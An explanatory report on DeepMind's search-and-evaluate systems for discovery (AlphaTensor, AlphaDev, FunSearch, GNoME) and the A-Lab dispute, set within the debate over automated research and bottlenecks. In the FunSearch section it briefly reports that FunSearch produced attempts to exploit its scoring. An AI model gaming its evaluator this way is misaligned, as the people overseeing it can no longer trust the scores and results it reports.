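# DeepMind's AI systems for scientific discovery and the debate about automated research, 2022 to 2025

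## Background: automatic checking and the debate about automated research

DeepMind is a London AI laboratory that has belonged to Google since 2014 and has carried the name Google DeepMind since April 2023. Its best-known early systems were AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. Between October 2022 and May 2025 the laboratory announced five systems that search for new algorithms (step-by-step methods for a calculation), new mathematical constructions or new materials:

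- AlphaTensor (October 2022) looks for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with fewer multiplications.
- AlphaDev (June 2023) looks for faster versions of small, basic computer routines such as sorting.
- GNoME (November 2023) proposes new crystals and predicts which of them are stable.
- FunSearch (December 2023) writes short programs that construct mathematical objects.
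- AlphaEvolve (May 2025) does the same with longer programs, for problems that range from pure mathematics to the running of Google's data centres.

The announcements drew attention well beyond mathematics and chemistry because they bear on whether AI will come to do research by itself, and how much faster science and AI would then advance. The five systems share a method, and its limits matter a good deal for these questions.

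### Proposals and scores

Each system runs a loop. One part proposes candidates, such as programs, crystals or lists of multiplications. An automatic evaluator, a program that scores or checks proposed solutions without human judgment, gives each candidate a number. The system uses these numbers to guide the next batch of proposals.

The systems differ mainly in how a score affects their later attempts. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) introduced AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. They subtracted one point for every multiplication, so training pushed AlphaTensor's neural network toward methods that need few of them. GNoME's network learns from the energies calculated in earlier rounds.

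FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a large language model, a model trained on text and code that can write new text and code, to improve a pool of programs. The model itself is not changed. It receives some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions, which the evaluator then scores. Repeating this cycle is called evolutionary search, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, compares it to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. After that, only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool, and the search deliberately keeps some variety among them, for instance in length and complexity.

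These systems work only if a machine can score the candidates they produce. AlphaTensor's search usually has more than a trillion possible moves at each step. If an expert needed one minute to judge a candidate, a million candidates would take about eight working years. A program can score them quickly and apply the same standard to all of them. But plenty of research has no such evaluator. It is much harder to write a program that judges whether a question is worth asking or whether an explanation is good.

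Some scores are exact. Algebra can show whether a method for multiplying matrices is correct, and Fawzi and colleagues set up AlphaTensor's search so that it can only finish successfully with a correct one. Other scores are proxies for what people want to know. GNoME counts a crystal as stable if, by calculation, there is no lower-energy mix of other known compounds for it to decompose into. The energies come from density functional theory, the standard approximate quantum calculation of a material's energy. A good score makes it more likely, but not certain, that a chemist could produce the crystal, and it doesn't measure whether the crystal would be useful.

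Calculated energies are proxies, and each is slightly too high or too low. A very large search that keeps the best-scoring candidates will therefore keep disproportionately many whose errors made them look better. Exact scores avoid this problem, but they can still measure something narrower than people have in mind. For example, the number of multiplications in a method can be counted exactly, but it is only loosely related to how long the method takes on a real chip.

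### Strassen's method

Matrix multiplication is the standard example of a problem with an exact score, and both AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve worked on it. Take two matrices with two rows and two columns, and write $a_{12}$ for the entry in row 1, column 2 of the first matrix, $b_{12}$ for the same entry of the second, and $c_{12}$ for that of the product. The school method computes each entry of the product from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second:

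$$c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

That is two multiplications for each of four entries, or eight in all. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
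m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

Adding and subtracting these seven products gives all four entries of the answer:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

The entry $c_{12}$ is the easiest to check. Written out, $m_3+m_5$ is $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the school formula. A computer can check the other three entries the same way instantly, and once every term matches, the method is correct for all matrices.

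Strassen's formulas save one multiplication in eight but use 18 additions and subtractions where the school method uses four. The saving grows when the formulas are applied repeatedly to larger matrices. One can cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and treat each block as a single number. Multiplying two such matrices then takes seven products of blocks, and each product takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, one can repeat the cutting ten times, which gives $7^{10}$ multiplications (about 282 million) instead of $8^{10}$ (about 1.07 billion), or roughly 26% as many. The extra additions matter less as the blocks grow, because adding two matrices takes far less computation than multiplying them.

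Not every economical method can be reused like this. Blocks are matrices, and with matrices the order of multiplication matters: $AB$ and $BA$ are usually different. Strassen's formulas carry over to blocks because in all seven products the part from the first matrix stays on the left and the part from the second stays on the right. Compare an identity that Shmuel Winograd used in 1968, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from a row of the first matrix and $y_1$ and $y_2$ from a column of the second:

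$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

The last two products involve only the row or only the column, so one can compute them once and reuse them for many entries. A 4×4 multiplication then takes 48 steps, one fewer than with Strassen's method. But expanding the brackets produces $y_2x_2$ where the answer needs $x_2y_2$. These are equal for numbers but generally not for blocks, so Winograd's method works only for 4×4 matrices of numbers. In 2022, a 4×4 method that works on blocks still had to take fewer than 49 steps to improve on Strassen's.

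The exponent in a method's multiplication count measures the long-run benefit of reuse. Each time the matrices double in size, Strassen's method needs seven times as many multiplications, so for $N \times N$ matrices the count grows as $N^{\log_2 7}$, or about $N^{2.81}$, compared with $N^3$ for the school method. More generally, a method that multiplies $n \times n$ matrices with $R$ multiplications and works on blocks has the exponent $\log_n R$. For 4×4 matrices, 49 multiplications give the same exponent as Strassen's method, 2.81, and 48 would give 2.79.

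Mathematicians write $\omega$ for the lowest exponent that any method of multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices can approach. It cannot be less than 2, since the answer alone has $N^2$ entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that decades of work had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that 9/4, or 2.25, can be reached. On November 24 it released a preprint arguing that no method can do better, and stated that it had formalized the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, reached the same 9/4 by an explicit construction, but calls the resulting algorithm "galactic", meaning that it is useful only for absurdly large matrices. Records for the exponent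 therefore differ from records for small matrices. AlphaTensor looked for better methods for small, fixed sizes, which a programmer could actually run.

### The debate as it stood in 2022

The idea that machines might take over research is much older than these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

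In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if AI systems could do everything people do to advance science and technology. His argument did not depend on superhuman intelligence. Innovation today depends on the number of human minds, which grows slowly, whereas AI systems can be copied. More copies would produce more ideas, including ideas for making AI cheaper and better, and that would pay for more copies. Karnofsky thought that something like existing machine learning could produce such systems, and used AlphaZero to explain how. One could in principle train an AI on a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement", with a panel of people to score its moves. He called this wildly impractical and suggested training other AIs to judge whether a paper is original or contains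 errors. Chess has rules that determine who won, but in most of science somebody has to build the evaluator, a difficulty that also limits DeepMind's loop.

Economists had meanwhile been measuring how productive research was without such help. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each of them achieves. Across many industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising steeply while the amount each achieved was falling steeply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Maintaining that pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

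Both optimists and sceptics can cite this finding. If steady progress needs ever more researchers, a technology that supplies them would be very valuable. But AI systems doing research would also be looking for ideas that are getting harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, compares research to fishing and argues that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". The paper also suggests that part of the difficulty may be that people need longer and longer to learn what others already know. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature might avoid that problem, but it could not overcome a real shortage of good ideas.

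The claim that AI speeds up science is often confused with the claim that AI speeds up AI research. A drug that arrives ten years early is a gain for science even if the next drug takes as long as ever. Good's intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and the resulting better AI improves it further. The gains from such a loop can still shrink with each round. If a 10% improvement leads to another of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on, the total levels off a little above 20%.

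Aghion and colleagues express the condition in an equation. Let $A$ be the level of technology, or of an AI's own ability, and suppose that machines do all the work of improving it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\varphi}$$

$\varphi$ describes whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. If it is above zero, growth accelerates, and in the model $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. If it is zero, growth is steady. If it is below zero, growth slows, even if machines replace every researcher. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find points to a low $\varphi$ on average across the economy, but it doesn't establish the value for AI research in particular, which Good's argument depends on.

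The most common objection to both claims is that the steps AI cannot do become bottlenecks. Suppose a project spends 90% of its time on steps that AI can take over, and AI makes them instantaneous. The other 10% still takes as long as before, so the project goes only ten times faster. The last few percent matter a lot, since the maximum speedup is twofold when half the time is automated but a hundredfold when 99% is.

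In October 2021, Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* named this as the weakest point in the argument. An AI might be unable to run the experiments it proposed or to get regulatory clearance, and even a fully automated laboratory might have to wait for results. Karnofsky answered that full automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough to automate a few activities that feed one another, such as making computers, solar panels and robots. Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody had yet shown in detail how those activities could run without people.

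The arithmetic above is also a little too simple, since it assumes that the remaining steps stay as they are. Aghion and colleagues point out that researchers freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which speeds up research even when the number of researchers stays the same. How far this goes depends on whether plentiful work of one kind can replace scarce work of another. For example, a clinical trial is not much of a bottleneck if a million simulations can stand in for it, but it remains one if they can't, however many are run. Aghion and colleagues think the natural assumption is that plentiful work can't replace scarce work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, restates this with an example close to Strassen's, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

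DeepMind's loop also has steps of this kind. People have to choose the problem and write an evaluator that rewards the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months on this because they often discovered what they had left out of the specification only after seeing what the search produced.

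## AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and FunSearch, 2022 to 2023

### AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced on 5 October 2022, plays a one-player game on a cube of numbers representing matrix multiplication. For 2×2 matrices, the cube has four cells along each edge, and its three edges correspond to the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer. A cell holds a 1 if the product of its two matrix entries is one of the terms added to get its answer entry, and a 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. For example, the cell for $a_{11}$, $b_{12}$ and $c_{12}$ does, because $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$.

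Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the places in the answer where their product goes. The game then subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the cube. Once every cell is zero, the moves add up to exactly the products the answer needs, so they form a correct method.

The school method clears one cell per move and takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, but its moves look bad at first. For example, his product $m_3 = a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})$ goes into both $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$. As an opening move, it clears one cell but fills three empty ones, so the number of non-zero cells in the cube rises from eight to ten. Later moves have to cancel these errors. A player that only made moves that reduced the number of non-zero cells would never find Strassen's method.

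AlphaTensor therefore looks ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more are needed to finish, a search explores where the suggestions lead, and the finished games train the network. Fawzi and colleagues also supplied five million worked examples. They made each one by picking random moves and adding them up into a cube, so they already knew a solution. Training took about a week.

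AlphaTensor's headline result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where Strassen's method applied twice takes 49. Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so an unwanted term that appears twice cancels out. This allows shortcuts that fail for ordinary numbers. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different 4×4 methods with 49 multiplications but none with fewer. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48, using complex numbers. AlphaTensor did better on other sizes. It found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the school method takes 100 and the best previously known method took 80. By combining AlphaTensor's small methods, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

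Fawzi, Balog and colleagues also looked for methods that run fast on particular chips, by adding the measured running time to the score. Their launch announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), reported methods 10–20% faster than commonly used algorithms on two chips, Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU v2. These methods used as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions, so the speedup did not come from the record-low multiplication counts. The new methods beat Strassen's because the compiler could merge their steps more efficiently. The 10–20% is measured against standard multiplication, so it includes a saving that Strassen's method already offered. A method tuned for one of the chips did less well on the other.

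Later in October 2022, two mathematicians in Austria replied with a short note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$ is still not the end of the story* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022). The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had cut the record from 98 multiplications to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer took its method, rewrote it step by step into equivalent forms until one multiplication became unnecessary, and got 95. They also applied their technique to the 64-multiplication school method for 4×4 matrices and reached a 47-multiplication method different from AlphaTensor's. A much simpler search could therefore match AlphaTensor's headline result without starting from it, though Kauers and Moosbauer already knew that 47 was possible. They did need AlphaTensor's method to reach the 5×5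 record.

#### Was it a dead end?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and one of the more careful critics of these systems, wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind "has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end", since it had not been able to extend the system beyond the original matrix problems. Davis cites no source, but the claim is probably based on a remark that appears in his earlier review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who worked on both AlphaTensor and FunSearch, had told *Technology Review* that AlphaTensor was "great at matrix multiplication, but basically nothing else".

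By then, DeepMind had extended AlphaTensor to quantum computing. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to circuits, the programs that quantum computers run. Circuits consist of elementary operations, one of which, the T gate, can require about a hundred times the resources of an ordinary one. The T gates of a circuit can also be written as a cube of numbers, and emptying that cube in fewer moves gives an equivalent circuit with fewer T gates. These cubes are larger than in the original game, up to 72 cells along an edge, so the researchers designed a new network. They also changed the rewards so that the system could use known shortcuts from outside the cube game. When those shortcuts were left out, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat the best published results on every benchmark circuit that it could process in one piece.

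Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In *Reusability Report*, Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) tested three small circuits on a single graphics chip, using code that DeepMind had released in place of the unpublished original. Without the shortcuts, they matched the reported T-gate counts on all three. With the shortcuts, they got 12 T gates on two circuits for which DeepMind had reported 4, and more computation reduced these only to 8 and 10. They thought further tuning would probably close the gap. They also found standard tools several orders of magnitude faster, and concluded that AlphaTensor-Quantum is probably worth the extra computation only for important circuits that many programs reuse.

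AlphaTensor can be used on another problem if someone can restate that problem as the same cube game, but few problems have that form. Davis's phrase "dead end" is therefore too strong, though Romera-Paredes was nearly right.

### AlphaDev

In June 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev applied the same kind of learning to ordinary computer code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) focuses on routines that sort three, four or five items. These routines matter because programs that sort long lists call them repeatedly.

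AlphaDev writes in assembly language, where each instruction corresponds to a single processor step, such as copying a value or comparing two. Each move in its game adds one instruction to the program. The evaluator then runs the unfinished program on test lists and compares the output with the correctly sorted lists. For three items, the test lists include every possible order. The reward depends on correctness and speed, which the researchers measured either directly or by counting instructions.

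AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items used 17 instructions, against 18 in the best human-written routine. For five items it used 42 against 46, and for four it tied at 28. To sort three items A, B and C, both routines first put B and C in order, so that B is no larger than C. The standard version then computes the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's version skips the comparison with C, because C cannot be smaller than B and the smaller of A and B is therefore already the smallest.

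DeepMind translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's libc++, a standard library that millions of programmers use. Its maintainers accepted them, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The launch announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reported improvements of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

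The figures differ so much because the 70% gain is for a list of five items, which the short routine sorts by itself. A program that sorts a long list spends most of its time splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces, and calls the short routine only when a piece is down to a few items. If every short routine had become 70% faster, an overall gain of 1.7% would mean that these routines had taken only about 2–4% of the total time. Someone who sorts large files would barely notice the change. Even 1.7% adds up across the trillions of calls a day that DeepMind estimated, but the combined saving depends on how often people sort and is little evidence of how good the discovery was.

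The 70% also depends on what AlphaDev's code replaced. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gain partly to the saved instruction and partly to "branchless" code, which avoids points where the processor has to choose between two paths. Processors predict which path to take at such points and lose time when the prediction is wrong. Programmers already knew how to write branchless sorting code. The 18-instruction routine that AlphaDev beat was an example, but the library hadn't been using it, so some of the 70% was available without any AI. The paper also compares AlphaDev with strong human-written routines for lists of *up to* three, four or five items, where AlphaDev's versions took only about 4–6% less time.

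For sorting five items, DeepMind gave the library a routine with 43 instructions instead of 42 because the longer version translated into more efficient C++.

Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. Starting from nothing, this search did worse than AlphaDev, even though it examined up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. When the researchers started it from a nearly optimal routine, it was more efficient than AlphaDev on branchless routines, but AlphaDev kept its advantage on routines with branches. The simple search in Kauers and Moosbauer's note had also done well from a good starting point.

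Besides sorting routines, AlphaDev produced a hashing routine, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup. The routine was 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and DeepMind released it in another public library. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that working instruction by instruction becomes limiting as programs grow.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, uses a language model to write programs in an ordinary programming language and searches through them. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on cap sets.

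A point in dimension $n$ is a list of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. In dimension 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one. Adding 02 would spoil it, because 00, 01 and 02 lie on a line. The cap set problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to dimension 6.

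FunSearch leaves most of the program to people. For cap sets, they wrote a simple procedure that ranks all the points, goes down the ranking, and adds each point unless it would complete a line. Only the function that does the ranking changes:

1. The system picks two of the better ranking functions found so far and puts them in a prompt, labelled as version 0 and version 1, followed by the empty heading of version 2.
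2. The language model, a Google coding model called Codey, fills in version 2.
3. The evaluator runs the whole program and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
4. The new function joins the pool, with its score.

The pool is split into separate groups so that one early success does not take over the whole pool. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with the best function from a surviving group. The fixed procedure never adds a point that completes a line, so even a poor ranking gives a valid cap set, though a small one. Most of the model's functions can therefore be bad without harming the search.

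In eight dimensions, where the space has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. This took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found a cap set that large.

#### Why the program mattered

FunSearch's record came as a program that people could read, although a list of 512 points would have established it just as well. Being able to read the code led to a further result on a related problem, which asks how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension $n$ rises. Their size behaves roughly like $C^n$, and before FunSearch mathematicians knew that $C$ lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184 by finding a better building block for large cap sets. The researchers noticed that its code treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, in a highly symmetrical way,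 so they told FunSearch to search only for building blocks with that kind of symmetry. Because there are far fewer of these, FunSearch could work in higher dimensions, and it raised the lower bound to 2.2202.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues called this the largest improvement in 20 years. It closed about 0.4% of the gap between the two figures. The procedure is arguably more interesting than the number, because the mathematicians got a usable idea from the program. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, called such solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers", according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Another team member, Alex Novikov, recalls there that FunSearch also produced attempts to exploit the scoring. Those attempts are also easier to spot when the program is readable.

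FunSearch was also tested on a more practical problem, bin packing, which involves fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible. In the version tested, each item must be placed before the next one arrives. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item into the fullest container that still has room for it. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise they usually choose a container with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill. The table gives the containers used beyond a theoretical minimum, as a percentage.

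| Test data | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest problems | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, largest problems | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated scheduling data, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated scheduling data, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The striking result in the last row comes from a test on data with the same statistical distribution as the data FunSearch used to develop the rule. When the distribution of item sizes is known, a rule can be tuned to favour gaps that are likely to fill up, whereas best fit assumes nothing about sizes. The comparison doesn't show how the rule would do on a different mix of items. Best fit was also not the strongest possible baseline, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier automatically designed rules that had beaten it.

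#### Davis's review

Davis reviewed FunSearch in January 2024 and found the excitement unwarranted, mainly because of how it used the language model. The model received two ranking functions and had to write another like them, about a million times over, without ever receiving a question about cap sets. Davis concluded that the results reveal nothing about its grasp of mathematics. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) likewise stresses the millions of repetitions before considering whether the model had "understood" anything. Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agreed. They believed that the model made little use of the comments users can add about the problem, and that it was best seen as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

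The model was nevertheless useful. Davis discusses an experiment in which DeepMind replaced it with hand-written random changes to the code. On one task, FunSearch's best run began 1,161 points short of the best possible score. It was 468 points short after 840 calls to the model and reached the optimum after about 1.7 million. The random version needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points. Evidently, training on human code had enabled the model to propose sensible changes, even if it did not understand their purpose.

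Davis was most impressed by the exchange with Ellenberg over the symmetry, but gave Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit". He also asked in the review which other problems DeepMind had tried, since the paper reports only four and does not mention failures. In a comment on a blog by Marcus, Davis later wrote that some of the paper's authors had confirmed the facts in the review, as far as they had checked, but did not agree with all its judgements.

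#### The mathematicians' follow-up

Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and three other mathematicians and physicists then rebuilt FunSearch so that colleagues could use it without special hardware. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), they ran it on three problems with seven language models, at a cost of between 50 cents and $20 a run. Their best cap set in dimension 8 had 448 points, well short of the record of 512, even though some of the models might have seen the record-breaking program in their training data. The more expensive models did not do reliably better, and two of the cheapest reached 448.

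With one model, eight short runs costing $4 in total did better than single long runs costing $25 on two of the problems and tied on the third. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect this is because the model sticks too closely to its own earlier attempts, which are included in every prompt.

Small changes in the set-up also mattered more than a mathematician would expect. One problem is to place as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. One can add points to an empty grid or remove them from a full one. FunSearch learned useful rankings for adding points, but its rankings for removing them did worse on average than random choice. In another test it quickly learned to recognize prime numbers, but had much more trouble with numbers that are five less than a prime, which is formally no harder. This fits Davis's view that the model draws on familiar code.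 FunSearch did, however, give the researchers an insight into the grid problem. It favoured points near the edge, for a reason they found obvious only after seeing the results.

### What each side concluded

DeepMind's researchers presented the three systems as early steps toward something much broader. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with language models. Their colleague Pushmeet Kohli said in an article carried by Scientific American, "It's not just novel, it's more effective than anything else that exists today." The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote of "a new age of scientific discovery". AlphaTensor and AlphaDev also suggested how a feedback loop in AI research might begin, because much of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. But AlphaTensor's 10–20% speedups were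 measured on single large multiplications, and they fall far short of AI that designs better AI.

Sceptics saw a few narrow successes that had each required a lot of human work. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that people had written problem-specific code for every problem FunSearch solved, and doubted that it would help much with cancer or batteries (Marcus, *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*). Davis noted that several exciting results in the history of AI in mathematics had led to nothing further, and considered FunSearch one of the least promising approaches.

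The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests about which problems suit FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that it works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a program with one replaceable part. They gave theorem proving as an example that does not meet these conditions. Davis accepted the conditions and only suggested changing "works best" to "works at all".

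DeepMind expected FunSearch to improve as language models did. Davis replied that even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no chance to use its abilities, because nobody would tell it what problem it was working on. This was an objection to FunSearch's design, which DeepMind could change, and the prompts in its later system AlphaEvolve can include an explanation of the problem.

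## GNoME and the dispute over new materials, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind announced GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) on 29 November 2023. Unlike the scores for cap sets, GNoME's scores are estimates, and much of the argument over the system comes from this.

### How GNoME works

The system repeats four steps, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*:

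1. It proposes candidates in two ways. One is to take a known crystal and swap some of its elements for others. A swap can be partial, so that only some of the atoms of one metal become another metal. The other way starts from a chemical formula alone.
2. A neural network predicts each candidate's energy, and the system drops those that look unstable. When a bare formula looks promising, software generates 100 random arrangements of its atoms.
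3. Density functional theory gives a more reliable energy for the candidates that remain.
4. The network trains on these results, and the crystals that turned out stable become starting points for more swaps.

The swaps alone produced more than a billion candidates, far too many to calculate with density functional theory, so the network picked which ones to calculate. It started with about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. At first, fewer than 6% of the structures it picked turned out to be stable, but after six rounds more than 80% did. For candidates that began as chemical formulas alone, the rate rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier work. These rates measure how often the calculations confirmed the network's predictions, and don't show whether a chemist could make the crystals.

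### The convex hull and the headline numbers

Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on what else its atoms could form. Suppose two pure elements, A and B, each have an energy of zero, and chemists know one compound, AB, with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts per atom, where lower means more stable. A search then turns up a candidate, A₃B, at −0.25. The three A atoms and one B atom in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, which average −0.20 per atom. A₃B has a lower energy than this mix, so it counts as stable.

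On a graph of energy against the share of B, the straight line from A to AB gives the energy of every mixture of A and AB. A₃B lies below that line. The convex hull is the lowest chain of such lines, and the stable crystals are at its corners.

Suppose the same search also finds A₂B, at −0.40. The four atoms of A₃B could become one atom of A and three atoms' worth of A₂B, which average −0.30. That is lower than A₃B's −0.25, so A₃B is no longer stable. Both compounds are below the hull that the search started with, but only A₂B is on the updated hull.

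GNoME's 2.2 million structures all lie below the old hull, like both compounds in the example, but only 381,000 lie on the updated hull, like A₂B. By the same calculations, the other 1.8 million have a lower-energy alternative, though some lie only slightly above the updated hull.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is evidence for the method, because GNoME worked from database snapshots taken in 2021 and chemists reported these crystals separately. But chemists seldom publish failed attempts, so the 736 successes are not enough to show how many predictions were wrong. When Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate version of density functional theory, about 84% of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project.

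In the launch announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) described the 2.2 million crystals as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They didn't explain the figure, but they said computational searches had found 28,000 materials over the previous decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. If the figure was calculated this way, it compares GNoME with earlier computer predictions, not with laboratory work. It also counts the 1.8 million structures that are not on the updated hull. The remaining 381,000 would take about 136 years. News readers were unlikely to notice any of this. The Next Web's *DeepMind's AI has found more new materials in a year* (2023), for example, compared GNoME's output with centuries of work by scientists.

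### A-Lab

On the same day, *Nature* published a second paper, which described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The paper seemed to answer the obvious objection that predicting crystals is not the same as making them. A-Lab's software chooses recipes by analogy with published ones, and its robots mix the powders and heat them. The robots then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other software interprets the pattern and suggests a new recipe if the first ones fail.

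*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. Merchant and Cubuk co-wrote the paper, and DeepMind promoted the result in its announcement.

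A group led by the chemists Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London then reviewed every claimed success, including two that had needed human help. The group concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that A-Lab had made no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerns disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same set of positions at random. Standard databases of calculated crystals put one definite atom in each position, so their predictions are always ordered, even where the real crystal would be a random mixture that chemists already know. An ordered crystal often produces extra peaks or different peak heights in its X-ray diffraction pattern, and a claim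 to have made one needs that evidence. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Mixtures of other known compounds explained some of the remaining patterns better. A-Lab identified a few compounds correctly, but other chemists had already reported them.

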